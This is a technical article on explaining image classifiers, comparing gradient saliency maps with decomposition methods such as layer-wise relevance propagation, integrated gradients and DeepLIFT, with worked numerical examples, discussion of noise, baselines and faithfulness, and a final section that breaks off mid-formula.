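# Gradient saliency maps and decomposition heatmaps: noise, background relevance and faithfulness

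## What a gradient map measures and what a decomposition measures

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label such as "car" or "volcano". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple arithmetic steps with weights (adjustable numbers) set by training on labelled examples. A network can be very accurate without providing a reason for a particular answer. One way to supply a reason is to make a heatmap by assigning a number to every pixel of the image and colouring the pixels accordingly.

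The colours in a gradient map show how strongly the network's output would change if each pixel changed slightly, while those in a decomposition heatmap show how the output itself is divided among the pixels. Gradient maps often look speckled and highlight areas, such as open sky, that seem to have little to do with the label. Several research groups have concluded that decompositions are more faithful, but that depends partly on what the map is supposed to be faithful to.

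### The score and its derivatives

A neural network classifier receives a greyscale image as a list of numbers x = (x1, …, xd), one brightness value per pixel. A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. The network computes one number per class and predicts the class with the highest number. The **score**, f(x), is the number for the class we want to explain.

Networks usually end with a softmax, which converts the scores of all classes into probabilities that add up to one. Most explanation methods start from the score before the softmax, called the logit. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave a reason for using the logit in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, when they described a related technique that constructs an image with a high score for a chosen class. The probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall, so a method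 based on the probability may describe the other classes instead.

The partial derivative ∂f/∂xi measures how the score changes when pixel i changes by a tiny amount and all other pixels stay fixed. A value of 3 means that raising the pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. A negative value means that raising the pixel lowers the score. The gradient, ∇f(x), is the list of all these partial derivatives. A single backward pass through the network computes the whole list, which makes the method fast.

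### Gradient maps

A **gradient map** is a heatmap of the size of the partial derivatives. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) used an early relative of it in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, but they differentiated the class probability instead of the score and kept the signs. In one test, they fitted a differentiable classifier to imitate another classifier that distinguished handwritten twos from eights in 16 × 16 pixel images, then took the gradient of the imitation. For some twos, the gradient highlighted the strokes that an eight has and a two lacks, and small steps along the gradient turned the two into an eight. Other digits did not fully change into the other class.

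Simonyan and colleagues brought the idea to a large network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They reasoned from a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant and the size of each weight is a natural measure of how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the score's partial derivatives. Their map shows the absolute value of each pixel's derivative or, for a colour image, the largest absolute value among the pixel's three derivatives. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, also computed a version that takes the square root of the sum of the three squared derivatives.

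Both recipes discard the sign, so a pixel that would raise the score if it were brighter looks the same on the map as a pixel that would lower it. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) defended this for photographs in *SmoothGrad*, because a ball can be dark on a bright background, which gives negative derivatives, or white on a dark background, which gives positive ones. For white digits on black, where the object always has the same colour, they thought the sign was worth keeping.

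Simonyan and colleagues expected pixels with large derivatives to lie on the object, and they used this idea in a 2013 contest for locating objects in photographs. They took the top 5 per cent of pixels on the map as a sample of the object's colours, then used a colour segmentation program to find the rest of the object. With five attempts per image, the method failed on 46.4 per cent of the test set, against 29.9 per cent for the winning entry. Their network was never trained to locate objects, so gradient maps must contain some information about location, although the segmentation program also contributed to the result.

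### Two sums and two questions

Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, set the two kinds of map side by side by asking what the pixel values add up to. For a gradient map they used the square of each derivative, and the squares satisfy

Σi (∂f/∂xi)² = ‖∇f(x)‖².

The right-hand side is the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steeply the score changes around the image. It does not include the value of the score.

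A **decomposition** gives every pixel a signed share Ri of the score, its **relevance**, and the shares satisfy

Σi Ri = f(x).

In many methods the shares add up instead to f(x) − f(x̄), the difference between the score of the image and the score of a **baseline** x̄, such as a black image. Authors call the requirement **conservation** or completeness. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that pass the score back through the network layer by layer, enforces it at each layer. In a colour image, each pixel has three relevances, one per colour channel. One can add them without discarding the sign. Positive relevance is evidence for the class, and negative relevance is evidence against it.

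Montavon and colleagues explain the difference using a network that detects cars. One would use a gradient map to answer "what makes this image more/less a car?" and a decomposition to answer "what makes this image a car?"

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017) illustrated the difference with a correctly classified photograph of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers. They argued that changing the flower pixels could make the image look more like a rooster, because the right change would reveal the covered parts of the bird. But the features that identify it as a rooster are its red comb and wattle. A sensitivity map would therefore highlight the flowers, while a contribution map would highlight the comb.

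The example is a thought experiment, and one step in it is loose. A partial derivative describes the effect of a tiny change to one pixel, whereas repainting flowers as feathers is a large change to many pixels, so a network could well have small derivatives at the flowers. The example still shows that the two questions can have different answers.

Baehrens and colleagues give an example that shows the same thing without the loose step. Their data form three clusters along a horizontal line, with the middle cluster in a class of its own. The probability of that class peaks at the centre of the cluster, so the gradient there is zero, even though horizontal position alone determines the class. They noted that second derivatives recover the horizontal direction but do not distinguish left from right.

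Sometimes people need to know how changing an input would change the prediction. Chemists developing a drug, for example, want to know which alteration to a molecule would lower the risk that it causes mutations in DNA. Baehrens and colleagues also applied their method to 6,512 chemical compounds, with a model that predicted whether a compound causes such mutations. Nine of the ten molecular groups already known to cause mutations had positive derivatives, meaning that adding such a group would raise the predicted risk.

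### A model with two pixels

A model small enough to work out by hand shows how far the two maps can diverge. Let the score be

f(x) = x1 + 3·x2,

where x1 is a pixel on the object, with value 2, and x2 is a pixel in the background, with value 0.1. The score is 2 + 0.3 = 2.3. The derivatives are 1 and 3, and their squares add up to 10.

| Pixel | Value | Derivative | Part of the squared gradient | Part of the score |
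|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 (object) | 2 | 1 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 2 of 2.3 (87%) |
| x2 | 0.1 | 3 | 9 of 10 (90%) | 0.3 of 2.3 (13%) |

The background pixel dominates the gradient map but contributes little to the score. Both columns are correct, because the model is three times as sensitive to the background pixel as to the object pixel, while most of the score comes from the object pixel. Using absolute values instead of squares would give the background pixel 75 per cent and leave the order unchanged. Because the model is linear, its gradient map is the same for every image, so the map would still give x2 90 per cent if x2 were 0 and contributed nothing to the score.

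Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, have a parallel example about money. A model predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar should look at the derivatives and choose the second investment. Someone who has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, and asks where the final $115,000 came from, should credit the first with $105,000 and the second with $10,000. (The paper prints the last figure as $1,000, a slip that its own total exposes.)

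The shares in both examples come from **gradient × input**, the partial derivative at a pixel multiplied by the pixel's value. Montavon and colleagues showed that these products also add up exactly to the score in deep networks whose units apply the ReLU function max(0, z) and have no additive constants. They interpret the product as requiring both that the feature is present in the image and that the model reacts to it.

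Two cautions apply to the right-hand column of the table. First, conservation alone is a weak requirement, since giving each pixel 1.15 also adds up to 2.3 but doesn't explain the score. Second, different methods can divide the same score differently in a nonlinear network. In a linear model, the sensible division is easy to agree on, and Ancona and colleagues proved that all the methods they compared coincide.

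The shares also depend on the baseline, which was zero, or black, in the calculation above. Suppose the comparison image instead has the value 1 at both pixels. Its score is 4, so the difference to explain is 2.3 − 4 = −1.7, and the shares become +1 for the object pixel and −2.7 for the background pixel. The background share is now negative and larger in magnitude than the object share. Smilkov and colleagues noted a related problem with multiplying by the input. If black has the value 0, this method can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the ball is the whole reason for the label. A gradient map needs no baseline, so it avoids this problem.

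### Conflicting names

The literature has no settled vocabulary. Simonyan and colleagues used "saliency map" to mean the gradient. Smilkov and colleagues reported that the term was also used for the output of LRP and similar methods, but they used "sensitivity maps" for everything. Montavon and colleagues used "saliency" for the value of the input, so in their terms relevance is sensitivity times saliency. A textbook chapter titled *Saliency Maps* covers both kinds of heatmap and lists seven names in use.

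"Local" and "global" are also used inconsistently. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient local, because it concerns small changes around one input, and call gradient × input global. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) follows them and adds that the two should be compared separately, because they capture different aspects of a model. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) reverses the labels, calling the weights of a linear model the global attribution and the weights times the inputs the local one. Here, "gradient map" always means the size of the derivatives, and "decomposition" always means shares of the score. "Saliency map" appears only in titles and in reports of other people's wording.

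### Irregular, on the background, unfaithful

Critics of gradient maps complain, often all at once, that the maps look irregular, mark the background, and are unfaithful to the model, but each complaint needs different evidence.

A map is irregular when neighbouring pixels have very different values, with no pattern that a viewer can make out. One can see this without knowing anything about the network, so it proves little about the network. Smilkov and colleagues allowed that the speckle might be accurate, because scattered pixels might be central to how the network decides. They also proposed that the derivatives fluctuate meaninglessly over tiny distances. Since both hypotheses predict a speckled map, the speckle alone can't show which is correct.

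To say that a map marks the background, one has to know where the object is and assume that the map should highlight it. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) states this assumption explicitly when it says that a saliency map ideally highlights the objects of interest. Smilkov and colleagues built it into their evaluation by defining a "visually coherent" map as one that highlights only the object.

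*Noise or Signal* (2020) used altered photographs to measure how much image classifiers rely on backgrounds. Classifiers could often identify the class from the background alone. They were also less accurate when objects were pasted onto backgrounds from random classes than when the backgrounds came from images of the same class. Both sets contained pasted objects, so the pasting itself cannot explain the difference. If a classifier relies on the background, a heatmap that leaves the background blank omits some of the information the classifier uses.

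Empty areas of an image can also be evidence. In their 2015 paper, Samek and colleagues discussed a handwritten 3, which differs from an 8 because it lacks the strokes on the left. They warned that a heatmap shows the classifier's view rather than the object's outline. This warning is not enough to defend a particular map, because networks can often use backgrounds without a given network having used the sky in a given photograph. Testing that requires changing the sky and measuring the change in the score.

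**Faithfulness** is the degree to which a heatmap reflects what the model's output depends on. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and treats an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful as possibly the worst case. For example, a program that outlined the main object in any photograph without consulting the classifier would produce smooth maps that stay off the background, but they would be worthless as explanations of the classifier's output. Ancona and colleagues saw this danger in judging heatmaps by eye, because people favour methods whose maps match their expectations over methods that may reflect the network more closely.

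The gradient map of the two-pixel model, by contrast, highlights the background, yet it gives the model's sensitivities exactly. Baehrens and colleagues observed that an explanation taken directly from a model's gradient follows that model by definition. The gradient map is therefore unfaithful only when someone reads it as a map of contributions, as many users do when they ask why an image received its label. Decompositions are meant to show contributions, but they have no comparable guarantee of faithfulness. Many different divisions add up to the same score, and, as *Saliency Maps* acknowledges, there is no ground truth (no independently known right answer) to check them against.

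## How decomposition methods divide a classifier's score among pixels

In a linear model, each pixel's share of the score is its weight times its value. A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, so a decomposition method has to get its weights from somewhere else. The methods differ mainly in where they get them, and that choice strongly affects how noisy the heatmap looks.

### Taylor decomposition

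A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by a linear one near a chosen point x̃. For a classifier's score it reads

f(x) = f(x̃) + Σi ∂f/∂xi(x̃) · (xi − x̃i) + r,

where ∂f/∂xi(x̃) is the partial derivative at x̃ instead of at the image, and the remainder r is whatever the linear approximation misses. If x̃ is a **root point**, meaning an input with a score of zero, the first term disappears. If r is also small, the terms of the sum add up to roughly the score, and each term can serve as a pixel's relevance:

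Ri = ∂f/∂xi(x̃) · (xi − x̃i).

In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) argued for expanding around a root, where the classifier's score is zero, because this is the point of greatest uncertainty. In their set-up, a positive score means that the object is present and a negative score means that it is absent.

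Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, describe a good root point for a photograph of a building as the same photograph with only the building blurred. The difference xi − x̃i would then be zero in the surrounding trees and sky, so those pixels would get no relevance, however large their derivatives were.

Such a point is hard to find. Searching for the nearest root takes many evaluations of the network and may not succeed. Many nearby roots are also useless because they lie slightly outside the range of realistic images, where networks behave erratically. The remainder can also be large. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues give the example f = x1·x2, where the two inputs matter only jointly. At the input (1, 1) the score is 1, but both derivatives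 are zero at the root (0, 0), so both shares are zero and the remainder is the entire score.

### Why gradient × input adds up to the score

For one kind of network, a usable root is always available. Take a network whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU and whose neurons have no biases (the constants that a neuron adds to its weighted sum). Doubling every pixel value doubles every number inside the network, because max(0, 2z) = 2·max(0, z). The same holds for any factor t ≥ 0, so

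f(t·x) = t·f(x).

Differentiating both sides with respect to t, and then setting t = 1, gives

Σi xi · ∂f/∂xi = f(x).

The left-hand side is the sum of gradient × input over all pixels, so the products add up exactly to the score. Montavon and colleagues reached the same result through the Taylor expansion, using the image darkened almost to black as the root. Darkening every pixel by the same factor does not switch any ReLU on or off, so the network is linear between the image and this root, and the remainder is zero.

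By the argument above, gradient × input adds up to the score for every bias-free ReLU network, even though these networks can be highly nonlinear. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state that this holds only when f is linear, which is too strict. With biases, the sum usually differs from the score. For example, ReLU(x − 1) has the score 2 at x = 3, but its derivative there is 1, so gradient × input gives 3 because it leaves out the bias of −1.

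### Passing the score back layer by layer

LRP starts with the score at the output neuron of the chosen class and sets the relevance of the other output neurons to zero. It then moves back through the network one layer at a time, rather than approximating the whole network at once.

A neuron k receives the activations aj of the neurons in the layer below, multiplies each by a weight wjk, adds a bias and applies the ReLU. Write zjk = aj·wjk for the contribution of neuron j, and zk for the total of all contributions including the bias. On the way back, neuron k has a relevance Rk, and a rule splits it into messages Rj←k to the neurons below. Two equations constrain the messages:

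Σj Rj←k = Rk  and  Rj = Σk Rj←k.

According to the left-hand equation, the messages leaving a neuron add up to its relevance. The right-hand equation defines a lower neuron's relevance as the sum of the messages it receives. Montavon and colleagues compare this to electric current, which is conserved at every junction and therefore across the whole circuit. Similarly, if relevance obeys both equations at every neuron, the pixels' relevance adds up to the score. In practice, some relevance usually goes to the biases, so the pixels' total only approximates the score.

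The equations do not determine the size of each message. Bach and colleagues stressed this when they introduced LRP, which they defined as a set of constraints that different algorithms could satisfy. They also showed that some solutions are bad. For example, if a linear classifier's score is divided in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution, the shares add up to the score, but they all have the same sign, so they cannot distinguish pixels that support the class from pixels that count against it.

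The basic rule, also called LRP-0 or the z-rule, divides relevance in proportion to the signed contributions:

Rj = Σk (zjk / zk) · Rk.

A small example network takes two pixels as input, x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, and has two hidden neurons, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) = 3 and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) = 1. Its score is f = h1 + 2·h2 = 5.

1. The contributions to the score are 3 from h1 and 2 from h2, so these are the relevances of the two hidden neurons.
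2. The value of h1 came from contributions of 2 and 1, so its relevance of 3 splits into 2 for x1 and 1 for x2.
3. The value of h2 came from contributions of 2 and −1, which total 1. Its relevance of 2 therefore splits into 4 for x1 and −2 for x2.
4. Adding the messages gives x1 a relevance of 6 and x2 a relevance of −1. Together they make 5.

The **epsilon rule** adds a small number ε to the denominator, with the same sign as zk:

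Rj = Σk zjk / (zk + ε·sign(zk)) · Rk.

This prevents division by zero but also absorbs some relevance, especially at neurons where the contributions are weak or nearly cancel, so the pixel relevances add up to a little less than the score.

### The epsilon rule and the gradient

In the small network, both hidden neurons are active, so near this input the score equals (x1 + x2) + 2·(x1 − x2) = 3·x1 − x2. The derivatives are 3 and −1, so gradient × input gives 6 and −1, the same shares that the basic rule gives.

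This happens in every ReLU network. Suppose that the relevance of each neuron k in some layer is its activation times the derivative of the score with respect to that activation, Rk = ak · ∂f/∂ak. This is true at the output, where the relevance is f and the derivative is 1. An active ReLU neuron has ak = zk, so the zk in the denominator of the basic rule cancels, leaving

Rj = aj · Σk wjk · ∂f/∂ak,

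where the sum runs over the active neurons. By the chain rule, the sum is ∂f/∂aj. So the relationship also holds one layer down, and repeating the step carries it to the pixels, where it reads Ri = xi · ∂f/∂xi. Inactive neurons have zero activation and zero relevance, so they change nothing. Ancona and colleagues proved the equivalence for the epsilon rule, with ε serving only to keep the arithmetic stable, and credited two groups with proofs from 2016. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) reached the same conclusion by a different route, and a numerical comparison there gave identical results for the two methods.

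*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that, because of the cancellation, computing gradient × input directly avoids the fraction and so needs no ε. The value of ε is somewhat arbitrary, and ε distorts the result most where the denominator is small.

The equivalence depends on the activation function. Ancona and colleagues showed that for any activation function g, the epsilon rule amounts to gradient × input with the derivative g′(z) replaced by the ratio g(z)/z. For the ReLU, both are 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its input is zero, so the ratio becomes very large when z is near zero. In their tests on networks with sigmoid or softplus (a smoothed ReLU) activations, the epsilon rule concentrated the relevance on a few pixels and gave no meaningful map.

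A map can satisfy conservation and still contain all the noise of the gradient. In a patch of clear sky, neighbouring pixels have almost the same value, so multiplying the derivatives by those values mostly just rescales them. If the derivatives there are speckled, so is the decomposition. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, showed this for VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier. With the basic rule in every layer, a photograph of a dog and a cat produced a tangled map. They attributed this to shattered gradients, the tendency of derivatives in deep networks to vary erratically from one input to the next, and noted that the same rule works well in shallower networks. Cleaner maps in deep networks must therefore come from rules that depart from the gradient, and conservation is not a reason to prefer those rules.

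### Rules that favour positive contributions

The **alpha-beta rule** treats positive and negative contributions separately. Write z⁺ for the positive contributions to a neuron and z⁻ for the negative ones. Then

Rj = Σk ( α · z⁺jk / Σi z⁺ik − β · z⁻jk / Σi z⁻ik ) · Rk, with α − β = 1.

Each fraction sums to 1 over the lower neurons, so when a neuron has contributions of both signs, its messages total (α − β)·Rk = Rk. Common settings are α = 2 with β = 1, and α = 1 with β = 0, which leaves out negative contributions. Kohlbrenner and colleagues write the same rule with a plus sign, α + β = 1 and a negative β, which can be confusing when comparing papers.

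The **gamma rule** is the basic rule with each weight w replaced by w + γ·max(0, w), which strengthens the positive weights. With γ = 0 it is the basic rule, and as γ grows it approaches the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0.

The score f = x1 − x2 is the simplest case in which the rules disagree. At the input (3, 2), it equals 1.

| Rule | Share of x1 | Share of x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 3 | −2 | 1 |
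| Epsilon rule, ε = 0.25 | 2.4 | −1.6 | 0.8 |
| Alpha-beta rule, α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Gamma rule, γ = 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta rule, α = 1, β = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All the rules except the epsilon rule conserve the score exactly, but they differ in whether they give x2 a nonzero share. Setting x2 to zero would raise the score from 1 to 3, so the basic rule's −2 correctly measures the effect of having x2 in the image. The share of 0 in the last row does not show this effect. Because the model is linear, neither depth nor noisy derivatives cause the difference between the rules.

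The same arithmetic suggests why rules that favour positive contributions give less noisy maps. Suppose a neuron receives contributions of 100 and −99 and has a relevance of 1. The basic rule sends 100 to one input and −99 to the other. If the two inputs belong to neighbouring pixels, the map shows a strong red dot beside a strong blue one. With α = 1 and β = 0, the inputs receive 1 and 0. No input can receive more than the neuron's relevance, so large opposing numbers do not build up from layer to layer.

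But allowing only positive relevance has drawbacks. Ancona and colleagues objected that such methods assume an image contains no evidence against the class, which was false in the tasks they studied. Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that using α = 1 and β = 0 in every layer of VGG-16 gave nearly the same map for the "Bernese Mountain Dog" score as for the "Tiger Cat" score. The rule tends to assign relevance to whichever features activate neurons throughout the network, regardless of the class. Later tests with randomized weights found that the maps were similarly insensitive to what the network had learned. The rule also assumes a positive starting score, and a negative one can flip the sign of the entire map.

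### Different rules at different depths

To get some of the benefits of each rule, researchers began combining them. Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe the usual recipe for networks such as VGG-16:

- In the fully connected layers near the output, where every neuron receives input from the whole layer below, use the epsilon rule or the basic rule.
- In the convolutional layers, where each neuron receives a small patch of the layer below, use the alpha-beta rule.
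- At the pixels, use a special input rule. The flat rule, for example, spreads a neuron's relevance evenly over its inputs.

Samek, Arras and colleagues explain why the rules go in this order. The top of the network is a fairly simple function, so a rule that follows the gradient closely does little harm there and keeps the evidence for different classes separate. Lower down, many stacked nonlinear layers make it hard to identify the positive or negative effect of a single pixel. They therefore prefer to give relevance to groups of pixels there, and favoring positive contributions encourages this. They also recommend the gamma rule for the convolutional layers. The lowest layer needs its own rule because preprocessing can make pixel values negative, while the alpha-beta and gamma rules assume inputs of zero or more.

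The heatmap's resolution depends on how far the flat rule is applied from the lowest layer up. For the dog and cat photograph, Kohlbrenner and colleagues got a map detailed enough to show the cat's fur pattern when they used the flat rule in the three lowest convolutional layers or not at all, but only a coarse blob over the cat when they used it in all the convolutional layers. A heatmap can therefore be smooth because the method was set to spread relevance evenly.

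To test the recipe, the researchers measured what fraction of the positive relevance fell inside a hand-drawn box around the object, using 50,000 photographs from ImageNet and about 10,000 from Pascal VOC. They reported that the combined rules located objects and distinguished classes better than a single rule applied throughout. They also covered either the object or the background with average colours, because a high fraction shows faithfulness only if the networks rely on the objects. Covering the object lowered the score more, which supports the assumption that they do on average, though not for every photograph.

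The recipe does not suit every network either. Samek, Arras and colleagues report that the epsilon rule worked well for a text classifier, as did α = 1 and β = 0 in every layer for a network that answers questions about pictures. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, they suggest starting with α = 1 and β = 0 in every hidden layer, then searching for better settings if an objective measure of quality is available.

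### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues chose the rules of LRP largely by judgement when they introduced it. Montavon, Bach and colleagues developed deep Taylor decomposition to give those rules a mathematical basis. It replaces a single expansion of the whole network, which is unreliable, with a small expansion for each neuron.

The derivation starts from the assumption that the relevance of neuron k is roughly its activation times a constant,

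Rk ≈ ck · max(0, Σj aj·wjk + bk).

At the output this holds exactly, with a constant of 1. Lower down, ck in fact depends on the activations, but Samek, Arras and colleagues argue that it does so only through sums over many neurons, which dilute the effect of any one activation. With ck held constant, the function above is a straight ramp wherever the neuron is active. One chooses a root point ã at the foot of the ramp, where the relevance is zero, and the Taylor expansion gives neuron j the share

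Rj←k = (aj − ãj) · wjk · ck.

There is no remainder, because the ramp is linear. The only free choice is the root point, and each choice produces a rule.

The roots of the score x1 − x2 are all the points with x1 = x2, and each root divides the score at (3, 2) differently. The root (0, 0) gives x1 a share of 3 and x2 a share of −2, as the basic rule does. The root (2, 2) gives shares of 1 and 0, as the alpha-beta rule does with α = 1 and β = 0. The root closest to the input is (2.5, 2.5), and it gives each pixel 0.5. This is the w² rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. The share for x2 is positive because x2 falls from 2.5 at the root to 2 at the input, which raises the score. The epsilon rule uses a point short of the root (0, 0), which is (0.6, 0.4) when ε = 0.25. The score at that point is 0.2, the amount missing from the sum in the table.

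In this framework, the basic rule can be noisy because its root, the origin, is far from the actual input. Samek, Arras and colleagues argue that comparing the input with such a distant point brings irrelevant factors into the explanation, whereas the roots behind the epsilon and gamma rules lie closer. The framework also yields rules for particular layers. When the inputs are ReLU activations, which are never negative, the root should not be negative either. When they are pixels, the root should lie between the lowest and highest possible pixel values, which leads to a first-layer rule called zᴮ. The general alpha-beta rule has no such derivation except when α = 1 and β = 0.

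Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, dispute that this provides a foundation. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each region of the input space but can change abruptly at a border. A first-order expansion is exact only if the root lies in the same region as the input. They proved that working layer by layer does not enlarge this permitted region. The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, so the permitted region may be tiny in a deep network.

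Sixt and Landgraf then analyzed the case where the chosen roots are permitted. If the roots stay fixed while the input moves within its region, the recursive expansion reduces to the gradient multiplied by the difference between the image and the root, plus any relevance remaining at the root. With a root at zero, this is gradient × input, including its noise. If the roots move with the input, the relevance in the layer below also depends on how they move. The theory doesn't restrict that movement, so a suitable choice can produce any heatmap, and they conclude that this makes the theory insufficient.

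The practical rules avoid this dilemma by treating ck as constant, but Sixt and Landgraf object to that too. The approximation could hold locally, but only if the root stays in the input's region, which the method doesn't ensure. They tested this on a network with three layers of ten neurons and random weights, using 1,000 random inputs. For the gamma rule with γ = 1, only 38.70 per cent of the roots had the same gradient as the input, a necessary condition for lying in the same region. The root is meant to serve as a point of comparison, but for 13.85 per cent of the roots, the network's output was identical to its output at the input.

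Sixt and Landgraf set out to refute a general claim, so one counterexample is enough, although an untrained network of this size is little evidence of how often the problem occurs in practice. They argue that the problem would be worse in deeper networks. Their proofs undermine the argument that LRP maps are trustworthy because they follow from Taylor's theorem. A rule without a sound derivation could still pick out the pixels that matter, and only tests on actual networks can show whether LRP does.

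No derivation singles out one rule, so the user has to choose. Sixt and Landgraf quote advice from a 2019 overview of LRP to ask the user "what kind of explanation is most understandable for him". Choosing rules this way favours plausible maps, which may not be faithful.

### Saturation

A different weakness appears in a network with one input and the score

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The score is 0 at x = 0, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 1, and stays at 1 after that. Many detectors behave like this. Once enough of a feature is present, more of it doesn't change the score. Researchers call the flat part saturation.

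At x = 2, the network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has a score of 1 and a derivative of 0, so the gradient map is blank and gradient × input is 0. The basic LRP rule also gives x no relevance. The hidden neuron ReLU(1 − x) is inactive, so all the relevance goes to the constant 1 at the output. The alpha-beta and gamma rules give the same result, because an inactive neuron contributes nothing for them to divide. The gradient is correct, since a small change to x has no effect on the score. But the score would be 0 if x were 0, so a map of contributions that gives x nothing is incomplete.

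**Integrated gradients**, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, deals with saturation by collecting derivatives along the way from a baseline x̄ to the image:

Ri = (xi − x̄i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi( x̄ + t·(x − x̄) ) dt.

The method blends gradually from the baseline to the image, averages the score's derivative with respect to each pixel over all the blends, and multiplies that average by the pixel's total change in value. In practice, according to Sarpong and Commey, a sum over 20 to 300 steps replaces the integral. In the example with x̄ = 0, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. Its average of 0.5, multiplied by the change of 2, gives x the full score of 1.

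The shares always add up to f(x) − f(x̄), with or without biases. By the chain rule, the pixels' terms at each step add up to the score's rate of change, and summing that rate along the whole path gives the total change in the score.

**DeepLIFT**, published by Shrikumar and colleagues in 2017, was designed to give a similar result with a single backward pass. It runs both the image and the baseline through the network, records every neuron's activation for each, and divides up the differences. At each nonlinearity, its Rescale rule replaces the derivative with the change in output divided by the change in input. In the example, the input to the ReLU goes from 1 at the baseline to −1 at x = 2, and its output goes from 1 to 0, so the ratio is (0 − 1)/(−1 − 1) = 0.5. The weights on either side of the ReLU are both −1 and multiply to 1, so the share of x is 0.5 × 2 = 1, the same as with integrated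 gradients.

Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually approximates integrated gradients well, particularly in simple models. The approximation fails when a network multiplies two activations together. In their example, ReLU(x1 − 1) · ReLU(x2), the score at (2, 2) is 2. With a zero baseline, DeepLIFT gives each input a share of 2, for a total of 4, while the shares from integrated gradients still sum to 2.

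Neither method necessarily removes the noise. In a ReLU network without biases, every point on the line from black to the image has the same gradient, so averaging the gradient along that line changes nothing. Integrated gradients with a black baseline, DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule then all give the same map as gradient × input. Real networks generally have biases, so the methods' maps differ, but often not by much. Ancona and colleagues compared the methods on Inception V3, a large photograph classifier, and found that all of these maps varied more between neighbouring pixels than maps made by covering parts of the image with grey squares.

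### Choosing a baseline

The remedy for saturation depends on the baseline, the point where the path begins. In the example, a baseline of 0 gives x a share of 1, a baseline of 0.5 gives it 0.5, and any baseline of 1 or more gives it 0, because the score is the same at both ends of the path. Each share correctly measures how much the score changes from that baseline to the input.

With several inputs, the baseline also changes each input's share of the credit. Sarpong and Commey use the function x1·x2 at (1, 1). Starting from (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input half of the score. Starting from (1, 0), it gives everything to x2, because x1 never changes. The path from the baseline to the input also matters. If we start from (0, 0) and raise x1 before x2, the score stays at 0 until x2 starts to move, and x2 again gets all the credit. The straight path that integrated gradients takes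 has the advantage of treating the two inputs alike.

For photographs, many programs use a black image by default, which hides black pixels just as gradient × input does. Switching to the average of the training images hides a different colour instead. For ImageNet the average is a uniform grey, so grey pixels are hidden. The blends along the path are also a problem, because a photograph faded almost to black is unlike anything in the training set, and training places no constraint on the network's derivatives for such images.

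A blurred copy of the photograph is closer to realistic images, but blurring changes almost nothing in areas that are already smooth, such as open sky. Those pixels get little relevance whether or not the network uses them, so a blank sky in such a heatmap is weak evidence that the network ignored it.

Another option, called expected gradients, uses many training images as baselines and averages the results. No single colour automatically gets zero credit for matching the baseline, and the pixels' shares add up to the difference between the image's score and the average score of the training images. The map then shows why this photograph scores higher or lower than a typical one, which may not be what the user wanted to know. If most of the training photographs contain sky, most of the baselines do too, and the map may give the sky little credit even when the network relies on it.

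## Mathematical accounts of why gradients vary sharply between pixels

Many decomposition heatmaps inherit the noise of the gradient, so explaining the noise in either kind of map means explaining why a classifier's derivatives vary so much from one pixel to the next. Researchers have proposed several causes, and each makes predictions that one can check:

- Each ReLU is either on or off, and the derivatives jump whenever one switches. If so, an invisible change to the image should alter the map, and replacing the ReLU with a smooth function should give smoother maps.
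- The map is accurate, because the network really does react to scattered pixels. A network that cannot react this way should then classify less well.
- The score is saturated in the features that matter most, so their derivatives are close to zero. Methods designed to handle saturation should then give cleaner maps.
- The score contains a part that is the same for every class. This part has no influence on the decision, but its derivatives still appear in the map. They should vanish if one explains the difference between two classes' scores instead of a single score.

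*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* proposes another possible cause, that features irrelevant to the class pass through the ReLUs. Several of these causes may occur in the same network.

### On/off factors in the chain rule

The derivative of a ReLU is 1 when its input is positive and 0 when its input is negative. In a network with one hidden layer, the chain rule gives

∂f/∂xi = Σk wik · sk · vk,

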